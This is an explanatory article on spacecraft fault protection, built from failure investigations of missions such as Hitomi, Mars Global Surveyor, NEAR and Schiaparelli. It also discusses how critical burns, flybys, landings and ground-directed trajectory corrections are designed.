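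When the company tested the motors, a positive command turned each array's mount clockwise, as the interface document specified. Someone noted that the two arrays rotated in opposite directions, and engineers closed the query with a comment that the flight software would allow for this. A test of the software and hardware together should have exposed the sign error at that point. Shortly before shipping the spacecraft, the team loaded a new safe-mode configuration and rehearsed a shortened launch sequence, but by then the arrays could not move.

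The omission was partly due to budget and schedule pressure. A move to a different shared launch brought the planned launch date forward from late 2024 to late 2023. Cost overruns at Lockheed Martin also pushed the mission over NASA's $55 million cap and triggered a cancellation review, according to Moon Monday's *NASA falters in communications yet again with Lunar Trailblazer failure*. NASA's board found that the team focused on known hardware failures and put too little effort into flight software and fault protection.

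After launch, the ground team was poorly organised. Signals took about a second or less to reach the spacecraft, so most of the delay came from the people working on the problem. The mission had no formal anomaly response team and no one clearly in charge once the faults began. Operators from JPL and Caltech lacked the command dictionary, which defines each command, and the flight software was a "black box" to them. Caltech remained responsible for decisions that only Lockheed Martin's engineers understood well enough to make.

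The on-call specialists were not there when the radio went silent at 4:30 a.m. and joined online between about 6 and 8 a.m. Some team members worked shifts of more than 24 hours. Operators were also unsure which commands had reached the spacecraft. The project had removed some telemetry to save money, and the operators did not fully understand how command authentication worked in safe mode. According to the board, a power specialist checking the battery's charge before contact was lost would have seen a serious problem.

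The search for the spacecraft continued until 6 July 2025. Ehlmann, Bellerose and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lunar Trailblazer Spacecraft Tracking and Mission Recovery Attempt* how they used telescopes and radar to work out when sunlight might fall on the panels again and restart the radio. They also used a testbed to study the spacecraft's behaviour under fault conditions, and found trajectories that could still have taken it into lunar orbit. They received no signal before the spacecraft was too far away to recover.

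### Mars Global Surveyor's unsafe safe mode

NASA lost contact with Mars Global Surveyor in November 2006, after ten years of operation. The failure began in September 2005, when operators updated the angle of its main antenna in two redundant control systems at different times and with slightly different precision. The mismatch was harmless, but operators later tried to correct it. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007) reports that in June 2006 they sent the correction to the wrong memory addresses.

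The misplaced data disabled the limits on how far the solar arrays could turn and corrupted the direction the antenna would point in contingency mode, the mission's name for safe mode. Neither error had any visible effect for five months.

On 2 November, a command moved the arrays away from the Sun to control their temperature. Without its limit, one array drove against its mechanical stop. Fault protection treated this as a stuck motor, switched to a backup controller and put the spacecraft into contingency mode. The response makes sense if an array really is stuck. According to Spaceflight Now, the whole spacecraft turns to point the stuck array towards the Sun and keep its power.

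The new orientation put one of the two batteries in direct sunlight. Electronic Design reported that the fault response did not check whether the orientation was thermally safe. The battery overheated, and the power software treated the heat as overcharging and cut the charge short on every orbit. The other battery could not support the spacecraft alone, and both were probably empty within 12 hours. Controllers could not see what was happening because the corrupted setting had pointed the antenna away from Earth.

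On Lunar Trailblazer, two fault responses sent conflicting commands to the same equipment. On Mars Global Surveyor, the stuck-array response changed the battery's temperature and the charging response reacted to that change, without any command passing between them. Searching the software for conflicting commands would not have found this interaction. To find it, engineers would have needed to model sunlight, heat and battery charge together.

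Controllers had one chance to see the problem in flight, during a 13-minute contact just after the fault. The telemetry showed alarms, but also showed the array moving freely on its backup controller, with no sign of immediate danger. Controllers called in engineers at once, but at the next contact, two hours later, the normal signal was missing. NASA's board found that the team had followed its procedures, but that the procedures were inadequate. The team had a better chance to catch the problem earlier, in June, when a second person could have checked the memory addresses before the upload.

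### Hitomi's false rotation

Gyroscopes have a small constant error, the bias. The software on Hitomi, which the Japanese space agency JAXA launched in February 2016, estimated this error by comparing gyroscope readings with a star tracker, and then calculated

rotation rate = measured rate − estimated bias

If the satellite is still and the bias estimate is wrong, the software calculates a rotation that does not exist.

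After each manoeuvre, Hitomi's software restarted the bias estimate with settings that let it change quickly, so that observations could begin sooner. The estimate would jump to a high value, then settle as star-tracker readings came in. According to JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), at about 4:10 a.m. Japanese time on 26 March the star tracker locked on to some stars but soon lost them, which left the estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees an hour. The reaction wheels then turned the satellite at that rate to cancel the false rotation.

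By 4:14 the star tracker was working again, but the software was set to ignore it whenever its reading differed from the calculated orientation by more than one degree. At 21.7 degrees an hour, the difference exceeds one degree in less than three minutes. The rule, meant to screen out occasional noise in the star tracker, now excluded the only sensor that could have corrected the mistake.

Over the next six hours, the wheels built up momentum. Electromagnets normally slowed them by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field, but the electromagnets could not work properly while the spacecraft's orientation was wrong. Soon after 10 a.m. the momentum passed its limit, and the software switched to a safe mode that used thrusters instead of wheels.

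The thruster settings were wrong. To turn the satellite, the software multiplied the requested turn by stored coefficients to get a firing time for each of four thrusters, then subtracted the lowest time from all four to save fuel. The coefficients for negative turns should have been positive, but an operator at a support company had entered them with minus signs. JAXA illustrates the effect with simplified values, in seconds.

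| | Thruster 1 | Thruster 2 | Thruster 3 | Thruster 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative turn, correct settings | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Negative turn, wrong signs | 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Wrong signs, after subtracting the lowest value | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Positive turn, correct settings | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Because the signs were wrong, a request for a negative turn produced the same thruster firings as a request for a positive one. When the software tried to slow a positive spin, it made the satellite spin faster. Hitomi broke apart at about 10:37, roughly half an hour after entering safe mode.

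The settings had been on board for 27 days. JAXA had decided to change them after Hitomi extended a long boom and its balance shifted. The written operations plan did not include this task. The operator had used the software tools before, but never for this job, and no manual explained that the signs had to change. One member of the support company asked another to run a simulation without saying that the thruster change needed checking. Nobody verified the result, and JAXA ordered the upload without noticing that this step had been missed.

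Controllers could also have caught the fault on the day of the breakup. Hitomi passed over overseas ground stations at 5:49, 7:31 and 9:52, and its telemetry showed the wrong orientation each time, but JAXA was using those passes to measure the satellite's distance and was not monitoring the telemetry. The first pass came almost five hours before the breakup. To respond, controllers might have had to arrange another route for commands, because they normally sent them only from Japan.

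### Would fewer automatic responses have been safer?

Lunar Trailblazer is the best evidence that a spacecraft can have too many automatic responses. No overvoltage occurred that night, so the spacecraft did not need its overvoltage response. Without that response, it would have avoided four false alarms and the conflict with safe mode. The arrays would probably still have faced the wrong way, because the launch settings used the same mistaken axes, and the power supply could still have reset for other reasons. But NASA's board judged that any one of the anomalies could have been recoverable given enough time. With fewer interruptions, operators would have had a better chance to correct the arrays permanently.

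Removing all the responses would also have removed the Uplink Loss Executive, apparently the spacecraft's command-loss response, which got the radio working when operators could not. The four hours of silence ended during its third run, a few minutes too late.

Mars Global Surveyor, too, would probably have fared better that day without its response to a stuck solar array. It would probably have stayed in its normal orientation, with the battery out of the Sun and the antenna usable, and controllers could have studied the alarms at the next contact. But the corrupted antenna setting would have remained, and any later entry into contingency mode would have exposed it. If an array had really stuck, a spacecraft with no response might have run short of power before anyone could help.

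Without its thruster-based safe mode, Hitomi probably would not have broken up. It was turning at about 22 degrees an hour, and JAXA calculated that even its weakest part would not break off below about 90 degrees a second, almost 15,000 times as fast. The spacecraft might still have failed more slowly. At the last contact, its panels were 123 degrees from their normal direction towards the Sun, its power was low and its wheels were close to their limit. JAXA did not simulate whether controllers could have saved it from that state.

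An additional automatic response, however, would probably have saved Hitomi. The satellite carried a sun sensor, but its designers did not use it to trigger safe mode. The sensor measured accurately only within 20 degrees, while normal observations could take the satellite up to 30 degrees from the Sun, so a monitor based on it might have interrupted observations needlessly. The designers relied instead on the calculated orientation, which was wrong in this failure. They also considered an automatic check for missing star-tracker updates but left that job to operators, who never received clear enough instructions for it.

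According to JAXA, a sun sensor with a wider field of view would have detected the drift once it passed 30 degrees and started a safe mode that used the reaction wheels. The switch would have reset the bias estimate and allowed the electromagnets to slow the wheels, and the satellite would not have used the faulty thruster settings. At 21.7 degrees an hour, a satellite turns through 30 degrees in 83 minutes, so the response could have come hours before the breakup.

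Hitomi's designers had reason to worry about losing observing time to needless safe modes, but the satellite was meant to work for three years. If each needless safe mode had stopped observations for three days, it would have taken about 350 of them to lose as much observing time as the breakup did.

The claim that fewer responses are safer therefore holds for only some responses, such as those that act on a single doubtful reading or put the spacecraft into an unchecked state. It fails for Hitomi, which would have been safer with the response it lacked. A better criterion is JPL's older rule that a response to a false alarm must not endanger the spacecraft. The responses on Lunar Trailblazer and Mars Global Surveyor both violated this rule.

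### Design rules and end-to-end tests

JAXA's first rule after Hitomi is that software may briefly reject a star tracker that disagrees with other sensors, but should not run for long on calculated orientation alone. The second is that when star-tracker data are unavailable, fault protection should use independent, direct measurements, such as sun-sensor readings or solar-panel power, to decide whether the spacecraft is pointing the wrong way. Either measurement would also have revealed Lunar Trailblazer's error, though the software would still have needed a correct way to turn the arrays back toward the Sun.

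Both agencies tightened their advice on uploads. JAXA wants operators to use settings that engineers verified before launch, and to test any others on a simulator before sending them. According to JPL's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss*, the Mars Global Surveyor board recommended reviewing non-routine changes before upload and checking that contingency modes cannot overheat the spacecraft. The board also wanted regular reviews of stored settings on long missions, because a setting that only safe mode uses can be wrong for months without anyone noticing.

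Engineers need to test fault responses in combination as well as one at a time, but testing every combination is impractical. A spacecraft with 250 response sequences, about as many as Dawn had, has 250 × 249 / 2 = 31,125 pairs. At 14 staff hours a test, the rate for STEREO's autonomy requirements, testing the pairs alone would take about 436,000 staff hours. Engineers therefore have to choose the combinations most likely to do harm. Obvious candidates are two responses that move the same equipment, or a response that turns the spacecraft and another that depends on the spacecraft's temperature or power.

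Tests should also begin from the damaged state that would trigger the response. After NASA lost Mars Observer in 1993, engineers simulated a suspected propellant leak and the rotation it would have caused. NASA's *Mars Observer Inappropriate Fault Protection Response Following Contingency Mode Entry* (1994) records that the onboard response would have been wrong for that situation. A test starting with a stable spacecraft could have failed to reveal this.

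For low-cost missions, NASA's Lunar Trailblazer board recommends more testing of the complete spacecraft when it contains many commercial parts, because a supplier's own tests cannot show how the parts behave together. It also recommends a more realistic ground simulator, and an anomaly response team in the control room until engineers finish checking out the spacecraft after launch. The board reasons that a mission that accepts more risk elsewhere depends more on its fault protection.

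The board shared its lessons with the team behind Escapade, a pair of Class D spacecraft bound for Mars, and NPR reports that NASA gave the spacecraft extra scrutiny before their launch in November 2025. Controllers expected a signal within three hours but heard nothing, because the ground antennas were pointing slightly the wrong way. The spacecraft were healthy, and both signals appeared once operators corrected the antennas six hours after launch.

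## Engine burns, flybys and landings that cannot wait for the ground

A critical event is an activity, such as entering orbit or landing, that must succeed at a fixed time and that a spacecraft cannot easily repeat. Entering safe mode during such an event can lose the mission even if it protects all the hardware.

Suppose a probe reaches Mars too fast for the planet's gravity to hold it, and must fire its engine against its direction of travel for half an hour around closest approach. If a fault puts it into safe mode five minutes after ignition, the engine stops and the probe flies past Mars into an orbit around the Sun. Recovery from safe mode typically takes about 43 hours. At 3 kilometres a second, the probe would by then be over 450,000 kilometres beyond the planet. Its battery would be charged and its radio would work, but it might not have enough propellant to return.

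Designers therefore make critical events fail-operational, so that the software carries on after a fault and leaves the diagnosis for later.

### Keeping a critical sequence running

The ground team first stores copies of the command sequence in the non-volatile memory of both computers, where a fault cannot easily destroy them. The team also changes the fault protection so that ordinary responses can no longer cancel the sequence.

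The backup computer is often off during cruise to save power, and starting it takes time. For an orbit insertion, a mission can run the same sequence on both computers, synchronized to the same clock. Only one controls the equipment, but the other can take over quickly. This gives little protection against a software error, which is likely to stop both computers at once. On the first Ariane 5 launch, in 1996, the main and backup guidance units ran the same software and failed within a tenth of a second of each other.

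If both computers restart, the software needs a record of how far the sequence had progressed, because starting over might repeat a step that should happen only once. Engineers therefore place checkpoints in the sequence at steps where it can safely resume. For an engine burn, the software also needs a record of the delta-v, or change in velocity, already achieved.

Suppose the Mars probe must slow down by 900 metres a second and its engine slows it by half a metre a second every second, so the burn takes 30 minutes. Ten minutes in, a restart stops the engine for two minutes. If a timed command still ends the burn at minute 30, the probe falls 60 metres a second short. If the software saved its measurement of the 300 metres a second of braking completed before the restart, it can run the engine until minute 32. Braking later and farther from the planet is less efficient, so the probe also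 needs spare propellant.

Before the burn, the team disables fault responses that would interrupt it to protect something less important, such as an overheating camera or a battery that might lose some capacity. Those problems can wait half an hour. Responses that help the burn continue, such as switching to backup thrusters, stay on.

| | Ground team, beforehand | Onboard software, at the time |
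|---|---|---|
| Start of the burn | Sets the time and direction | Turns the probe and starts the engine |
| End of the burn | Sets the required delta-v | Stops the engine when its sensors show that delta-v |
| Broken equipment | Chooses the order of backups | Detects the failure and switches |
| Restart | Places checkpoints and sets a deadline for resuming | Finds the last checkpoint and checks the time left |
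| Abort | Sets the limits and writes the abort commands | Compares measurements with the limits |

The software can choose only within narrow limits, and the quality of most of its choices depends on the settings it received. It also needs a correct clock, which Boeing's Starliner capsule lacked on its 2019 flight.

### When an alarm should stop a burn

Even a fail-operational design needs a rule for giving up, because an engine that is coming apart can destroy the spacecraft. Let *q* be the probability that an alarm is real, *s* the mission's chance of success if it continues with a real fault, and *a* its chance of success after an abort. If continuing through a false alarm does no harm, then aborting is the better choice when

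*q* > (1 − *a*) / (1 − *s*)

Suppose a fault leaves a one in five chance of success if the burn continues, so *s* is 0.2. A spacecraft that can easily try again might have an *a* of 0.95, so it should abort if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds about 6%. For a probe with one chance to enter orbit, *a* might be 0.1. The right-hand side is then greater than 1, so the probe should continue even if the alarm is certainly real.

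Engineers can only estimate these values, and they use their estimates to set the abort limits before the event. The aborts on NEAR in 1998 and Akatsuki in 2010 show how the estimates can be wrong and how an abort can be right even when it delays the mission by years.

### NEAR's false alarm

NASA's Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous spacecraft, NEAR, began the first of four burns to match speed with the asteroid Eros on 20 December 1998. The main engine was due to run for 15 minutes but shut down within a fraction of a second. A signal took almost 21 minutes to reach Earth, so controllers saw events only after they had happened and could not intervene. Contact ended 37 seconds after the shutdown and did not return for 27 hours.

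*The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999) traces the abort to a limit on sideways acceleration. The limit, 0.10 metres per second squared, was meant to detect an engine pushing in the wrong direction, but the normal jolt of ignition probably exceeded 0.15. The software averaged four readings taken a hundredth of a second apart, too short a span to smooth out the jolt. The engine had produced a similar jolt on its only previous firing in flight, in July 1997, but the team had missed its significance.

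The abort alone need not have done much harm. Eros has very weak gravity, so NEAR could approach it again, and the team had already loaded a second burn for the following day. But the abort commands mistakenly omitted the instructions to move control of the spacecraft's orientation from the thrusters back to the reaction wheels. The thrusters began turning NEAR towards the Sun, the abort script then cut their power, and the wheels could not stop the turn in time.

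The software then fired thrusters to offload the wheels. For a few seconds after the first attempt ended, the thrusters still had power and still controlled pointing, so they fired again and put momentum back into the spacecraft. A fault-protection rule was meant to limit thruster use by switching between two control computers whenever the thrusters had been in use for 300 seconds. After five switches the rule disabled itself, which removed the only limit on how long the thrusters could fire. Eight more offloading attempts followed over seven hours, the longest lasting more than 1,000 seconds, and probably used most of the lost fuel. NEAR lost 29 kilograms of fuel in total, enough for a delta-v of 96 metres a second.

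The review board ran more than 128 simulations and could account for roughly the first 47 minutes. It never fully explained why the spacecraft then took so long to recover.

Within two days, the team knew enough about the abort to plan another burn. On 3 January 1999 the engine ran for 24 minutes and changed NEAR's speed by 940 metres a second. By then the spacecraft was almost a million kilometres from Eros, according to *NEAR Mission Design* by Dunham, McAdams and Farquhar. It entered orbit in February 2000, 13 months late, with enough fuel for its original mission but little or no margin.

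A rule that aborted readily made sense for NEAR because the spacecraft could approach its target again. The mistakes were the limit and the abort commands, which made *a* much lower than the team believed. Hoffman and colleagues recommend ignoring the accelerometers during the brief jolt at ignition, or at least filtering them more heavily. The more useful lesson is to test aborts as well as the burn, since the team had simulated the burn on its hardware simulator without trying an abort. When engineers later simulated aborts, every run showed the harm the abort script did. The board judged that with a correct script, NEAR could probably have made a backup burn and entered orbit on schedule.

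### Akatsuki's broken engine

The Japanese orbiter Akatsuki had a much weaker second chance when it reached Venus on 7 December 2010. It needed a 12-minute burn to enter orbit, but Venus blocked its radio signal less than two minutes after ignition. The engine stopped after 158 seconds (Nakamura, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2017, *Return to Venus of the Japanese Venus Climate Orbiter AKATSUKI*).

Salt had formed in a valve between the helium tank and the fuel tank, so too little helium got through to keep the fuel under pressure. The engine received less and less fuel while the flow of oxidizer stayed the same, and the mixture burned hotter than the engine could withstand. Lorenz's *Back from the brink* uses the recorded telemetry to show that thrust dropped sharply after 152 seconds as part of the ceramic nozzle broke off. The remaining thrust pushed partly sideways, and the spacecraft's rate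 of turn climbed to about 12 degrees a second.

Six seconds after the break, the software closed the oxidizer valve and the engine stopped, according to the Planetary Society's *Akatsuki update*. The software also switched attitude control from the thrusters to the reaction wheels, and put the spacecraft into safe mode at 375 seconds. Controllers expected a signal when Akatsuki came out from behind Venus at 9:12 a.m. Japanese time. They found the spacecraft at 10:26, on a path that would take it around the Sun.

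Aborting was right because, at 12 degrees a second, Akatsuki would have made a full turn every 30 seconds, and thrust in constantly changing directions could not have slowed it into orbit. With *s* close to zero, even a small chance of a later recovery justified saving the spacecraft and its remaining propellant.

It is harder to say whether the software should have acted sooner. Fuel pressure had been falling since ignition, and a monitor on it could have stopped the engine before the nozzle broke. That might have preserved the engine for another attempt, but it would have meant abandoning an insertion still under way. Lorenz points out that a weak engine can sometimes compensate by running longer. Falling pressure alone would have been a poor reason to abort unless engineers had known in advance how hot the engine would get, which they learned only from ground tests after the failure.

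In September 2011 the team tested Akatsuki's engine and got about a tenth of the thrust it expected. It gave up on the engine, released 65 kilograms of oxidizer that the small thrusters could not use, and adjusted the spacecraft's path to meet Venus again. On the way, the spacecraft was exposed to sunlight up to 38% stronger than the maximum its designers had expected in Venus orbit. It entered orbit in December 2015 using its small thrusters. JAXA's *Akatsuki returns to Venus* puts the farthest point of that first orbit at about 440,000 kilometres from the planet, compared with 80,000 in the original plan.

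Akatsuki entered orbit five years late after a justified abort, while NEAR entered orbit 13 months late after an unjustified one. The delay depends mostly on when the spacecraft can next reach its target, so it is a poor measure of whether the abort was justified.

### New Horizons and the week before Pluto

A flyby sets as firm a deadline as an engine burn, even though it needs no burn at closest approach. NASA's New Horizons was due to pass Pluto on 14 July 2015 after a journey of more than nine years. The spacecraft could not slow down or turn back, and sending a command and receiving the reply took almost nine hours.

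New Horizons gave the ground authority over faults until seven days before its closest approach to Pluto, when the nine-day flyby sequence started and the software took over that authority. According to *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning* (Bowman, 2023), the team chose this date because it expected to need about four days to recover from a fault it had never seen before, and most of the essential observations began three days before closest approach.

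The team used almost all of that allowance. On 4 July, ten days before the flyby, the main computer became overloaded while writing the flyby sequence to its permanent memory and compressing science data at the same time. Fault protection stopped detecting the computer's "heartbeat" signal, handed control to the backup computer and put the spacecraft into safe mode. Controllers lost the spacecraft's signal at 1:54 p.m. US Eastern time and found it again 77 minutes later, coming from the backup side.

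The team had time for four signal round trips before the flyby sequence was due to start. They planned the recovery around three and kept the fourth in reserve. Engineers approved a plan that evening, sent the first recovery commands at 3:40 the next morning, and returned control to the original computer early on 6 July. The flyby sequence started on time on 7 July. Lakdawalla (2015), in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*, reports that the mission lost 30 of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the close approach, and that none of the 30 was essential.

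NASA concluded that no hardware or software fault had occurred and blamed a timing flaw in the command sequence. Under the broader definition, which includes wrong data, the flawed sequence was a fault. Safe mode was a good response on 4 July because the spacecraft was still far from Pluto and operators had time to find the conflict and make sure the flyby sequence was intact.

The same response on 14 July could have ruined the flyby. For those nine days the team put New Horizons into a special encounter mode. Rogers and Flanigan explain in *New Horizons Encounter Rehearsal Planning and Execution* that in any other mode a severe fault, such as a computer reset or a failed pointing sensor, would suspend the sequence and set the spacecraft spinning in safe mode. In encounter mode, fault protection would try to save as many observations as possible and leave the sequence running. The software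 could still enter safe mode, but only after a preset timeout, according to Hersman and colleagues (2023) in *The New Horizons Spacecraft*.

A restarted computer would rejoin the timeline at the current time instead of returning to a checkpoint, because Pluto would have moved out of position for any missed picture. Recovery would take about seven minutes, so planners scheduled a repeat of every essential observation, with enough time between the two for a restart. They also stored the most important data on both of the spacecraft's recorders.

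These precautions were worthwhile because New Horizons' computers had been resetting about once a year, ten times as often as engineers had predicted before launch. At that rate, the chance of a reset was about 1 in 40 during the nine-day sequence and about 1 in 400 during the 22 hours around closest approach when the spacecraft was out of contact.

People made the larger decisions. They searched images for dust and undiscovered moons that might damage New Horizons, and prepared an alternative sequence that would turn its main antenna forward as a shield for the four most dangerous hours. They found no hazard and chose the normal sequence. They could also shift the timeline by up to 450 seconds if images taken late in the approach showed that the spacecraft would arrive early or late. Each day from 7 to 12 July, they decided that the error was small enough to leave the timeline alone. The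 spacecraft passed 45 kilometres from its aim point and 88 seconds early, within the margin the observations allowed.

Rehearsals helped the team trust this arrangement. New Horizons rehearsed the busiest 22 hours of the sequence in deep space in 2012, and almost all nine days of it in 2013. Just before the flyby, the spacecraft sent a sample of each instrument's best data to Earth in case it did not survive.

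### Landing: which sensor to believe

Once a lander has dropped its parachute or used most of its propellant, it cannot wait. An abort has almost no chance of success, so the software must keep determining, within seconds, how high the lander is and how fast it is falling. Three landers were lost even though each had at least one sensor with the correct information.

Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its descent on 3 December 1999. It sent no telemetry on the way down, so investigators could identify only a probable cause. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that the software probably shut off the engines too early because of a false signal from the touchdown sensors in the legs. When the legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, the jolt could make a sensor signal a landing for a few hundredths of a second. The software required two consecutive readings, but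 they came only a hundredth of a second apart, so the false signal could pass this check and stay in memory. At 40 metres, the software began to act on touchdown signals and would have shut off the engines because of the stored one. The lander was falling at 13 metres a second at that point and would have hit the ground at about 22 metres a second.

Clearing the memory at 40 metres would have prevented this. So would a check against the radar, which would have shown that the lander was still 40 metres above the ground.

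In October 2016, the software on the European lander Schiaparelli misused correct radar data because it had miscalculated the lander's orientation. The European Space Agency's inquiry found that when the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The sensor stayed at its maximum reading for about a second, and the software added up that reading as if the lander were turning that fast the whole time. Its estimate of the lander's orientation ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, almost upside down.

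The radar measured distance along its beam, and the software converted this into altitude using

altitude = measured distance × cos(angle from vertical)

The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a radar distance of 4 kilometres would become an altitude of about −3.9 kilometres. Because the software calculated that the lander was below the surface of Mars, it released the parachute and shut off the thrusters after three seconds. Schiaparelli fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at roughly 150 metres a second.

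Schiaparelli's software detected that the radar disagreed with its other estimates. After five seconds it accepted the radar anyway, because a landing was impossible without it. This resembles JAXA's later rule that software should not reject a disagreeing sensor for long, but it was not enough on Schiaparelli because the software combined the correct radar reading with the wrong orientation. A check for negative altitude would have exposed the problem, although the software would also have needed another way to work out which way was down.

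The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander in April 2023 after the lander's software made the opposite choice. As the lander crossed the rim of a crater, the ground beneath it dropped by about 3 kilometres, and its altimeter correctly measured a sudden increase in height. The software's filter for implausible readings rejected the altimeter, much as Hitomi's software had rejected a working star tracker, and the software relied on its own calculated altitude instead. It estimated that the lander had reached the surface when the lander was still about 5 kilometres up. The lander kept descending slowly under power until it ran out of propellant, and then fell.

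A stricter filter might have saved Mars Polar Lander, but filtering out sensor readings led to the loss of ispace's lander. Engineers therefore have to use information from the ground to decide in advance what each sensor should report at each stage, rather than simply making the software more or less strict. Maps of the Moon already showed the crater rim, but ispace had changed the landing site after a major design review, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain along the new approach.

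ispace's second lander, Resilience, crashed in June 2025 with a different problem. Its laser rangefinder did not provide valid readings until too late for the lander to slow down. Better rules for settling disagreements would not have helped, because the software had no other direct measurement of altitude to compare. It needed either a second type of altimeter or a rangefinder that worked from higher up.

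### Parker Solar Probe's long critical event

A landing takes minutes, but Parker Solar Probe has to keep its heat shield pointed at the Sun for days on each close pass, often without contact with Earth.

In *Integrating Reliability Engineering with Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems*, Jones, Fretz and colleagues (2019) count the steps just after launch that opened the solar panels and charged the battery as the mission's only formal critical sequence. For the solar passes, they define critical faults, which threaten the spacecraft whenever they occur and need a response within a limited time. The software must keep control of the spacecraft's orientation, the angle of its solar panels and the cooling system that carries heat away from them.

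Loss of orientation leaves the least time to respond. At its closest, Parker is 9.86 solar radii from the Sun's centre, according to NASA's *GNC Performance, Verification, and Characterization for Mission Success* (2019). Sunlight there is about 475 times as strong as at Earth, roughly 650 kilowatts per square metre. A bare aluminium panel 2 millimetres thick, facing the Sun and absorbing a fifth of that light, would warm by about 27 °C every second at first. A small tilt would expose less of the spacecraft, and at a shallower angle, so it would heat more slowly, but the software still has to correct a serious pointing error in seconds or tens of seconds. A warning to Earth and a reply would take about 16 minutes.

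The pointing error is hard to detect because the usual sensors may not work so close to the Sun. MathWorks' *Aiming Parker Solar Probe at the Sun with Simulink GNC Software* explains that designers had to plan for the loss of both star trackers, and that the ordinary sun sensors work only farther out. Parker also has seven solar limb sensors for use near the Sun. Made by Redwire, they sit behind the edge of the shield and stay in shadow while the spacecraft points correctly. When it starts to tilt, the edge of the Sun comes into view of one or more of them, and their signals show how far the spacecraft has turned.

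NASA's *Fault Management Peer Review* (2013), written five years before launch, describes a two-stage software response. When a limb sensor first detects sunlight, the guidance software tries to turn the spacecraft back without entering safe mode, so that the software keeps running when it is most needed. If the tilt passes a larger angle, which engineers had not yet set in 2013, a separate fault-protection rule starts safe mode.

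Parker Solar Probe cannot stop and wait as an ordinary spacecraft would. It has three safe modes, and the fault determines which one it enters. For heat and power problems, including too much sunlight on the body, it enters a mode built around the solar panels. After repeated computer restarts it enters a standby mode, and if its command-loss timer expires it enters a mode in which it tries to contact Earth. It repairs smaller faults confined to one subsystem locally and continues measuring.

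To identify urgent faults, engineers extended the usual table of possible failures. For each failure, they asked whether it could let sunlight reach the protected parts of the spacecraft. They also recorded how long the software's detection, the signal to respond, and the repair would each take. If the total was longer than the hardware could survive, the design had to change before launch, because operators on Earth could not intervene in time.

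## Why ground teams keep authority over orbit corrections

A spacecraft on its way to another planet never follows its planned path exactly. The rocket releases it a little too fast or in slightly the wrong direction, sunlight pushes on it, and every small thruster firing changes its speed. Navigators correct the path with short engine burns called trajectory correction manoeuvres. They usually have days to plan one, whereas Parker Solar Probe may have only seconds to correct its pointing. On almost all deep-space missions, people on the ground decide whether to make each burn, how large it should be and when it should start, and the spacecraft then carries it out.

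### From tracking data to a burn

JUICE, the European Space Agency's mission to Jupiter's moons, flew past the Moon on 19 August 2024 and past the Earth a day later, using the gravity of both to change its path. The Moon's gravity would magnify any error in that path. Syndercombe, Castellini and colleagues (2025) show in *The JUICE Navigation Campaign for the First Combined Lunar-Earth Gravity Assist* that an uncertainty of about 2 kilometres at the Moon became almost 100 kilometres at the Earth.

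The team tracked JUICE in three ways, including ranging and Doppler tracking. In ranging, a ground station sends a signal, the spacecraft returns it, and the travel time gives the distance, with a random error of about 5 metres for JUICE. Doppler tracking uses the change in the signal's frequency to measure how fast the spacecraft is moving towards or away from the station, to about 0.2 millimetres a second. Both measure only along the line of sight, so navigators must infer sideways motion from how the readings change over days and weeks.

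Interferometry measures the direction to the spacecraft. Two stations far apart record the same signal, and the difference in arrival time gives the angle. The stations also observe a quasar, a very distant object whose position astronomers know precisely, to cancel errors that affect both recordings. JUICE's navigators assumed a timing error of 0.1 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel 3 centimetres. For stations 10,000 kilometres apart, that produces an error of about 300 metres in the estimated sideways position of a spacecraft 100 million kilometres away.

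Orbit determination combines these measurements. The software calculates a path and predicts what the stations should have measured. It adjusts its estimates of the starting position and velocity, the force of sunlight and the effect of each small thruster firing until the predictions fit the data. Before JUICE's first correction, navigators fitted ten weeks of data from 35 tracking sessions. They found the spacecraft would pass about 100 kilometres from its best aim point at the Moon, with an uncertainty of 11 kilometres.

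| Date in 2024 | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 July | Stations begin tracking JUICE daily instead of two or three times a week |
| 8–13 July | Pairs of stations make six interferometric measurements |
| 17 July, 06:00 UTC | Navigators stop adding data and estimate the orbit |
| By 18 July | Engineers design the burn, the team decides to make it, and navigators deliver the commands |
| 18–21 July | Flight controllers combine these with the spacecraft's other commands and send them, keeping one contact in reserve |
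| 22 July, 03:00 UTC | JUICE fires its thrusters |
| From 31 July | A new estimate puts the path 3 kilometres from the target, and the team cancels the next burn |

Independent checks take up part of those five days. A separate team at the agency checks each step with its own software. For the Curiosity rover's flight to Mars, the navigation and spacecraft teams each calculated the thruster firings for every burn and compared results before sending commands. Wong, Kangas and colleagues report in *Mars Science Laboratory Propulsive Maneuver Design and Execution* that the two versions of a 19-minute firing in the first correction differed by 0.6 seconds.

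The team then has to approve the burn. On Europa Clipper, which NASA launched towards Jupiter in October 2024, managers ask whether the orbit estimates are stable and their errors are small compared with the planned correction. They also ask whether the spacecraft is healthy, engineers have validated the commands, and team members are "alert and sufficiently rested". The mission cancelled three of its first seven planned burns, according to *Europa Clipper* (Cangahuala, Johnson and colleagues, 2026).

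During the burn, the spacecraft controls its own thrusters. JUICE ends burns larger than 10 centimetres a second when its accelerometers measure the required change in velocity, and ends smaller ones after a set number of thruster pulses. Afterwards, navigators use new tracking data to reconstruct the actual change in velocity. JUICE's correction fell short by about 0.5 millimetres a second.

Teams can work faster when they have to. Curiosity's navigators stopped collecting data seven days before each early burn, but they planned to stop only 13 hours before the last two and 5 hours before an emergency burn. JUICE's team allowed 10 hours to prepare an emergency correction, including work outside normal hours.

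### What a correction costs

Ignoring gravity, an error in velocity produces an error in position equal to the velocity error multiplied by the time. An error of 1 centimetre a second therefore grows to

0.01 m/s × 86,400 s = 864 m

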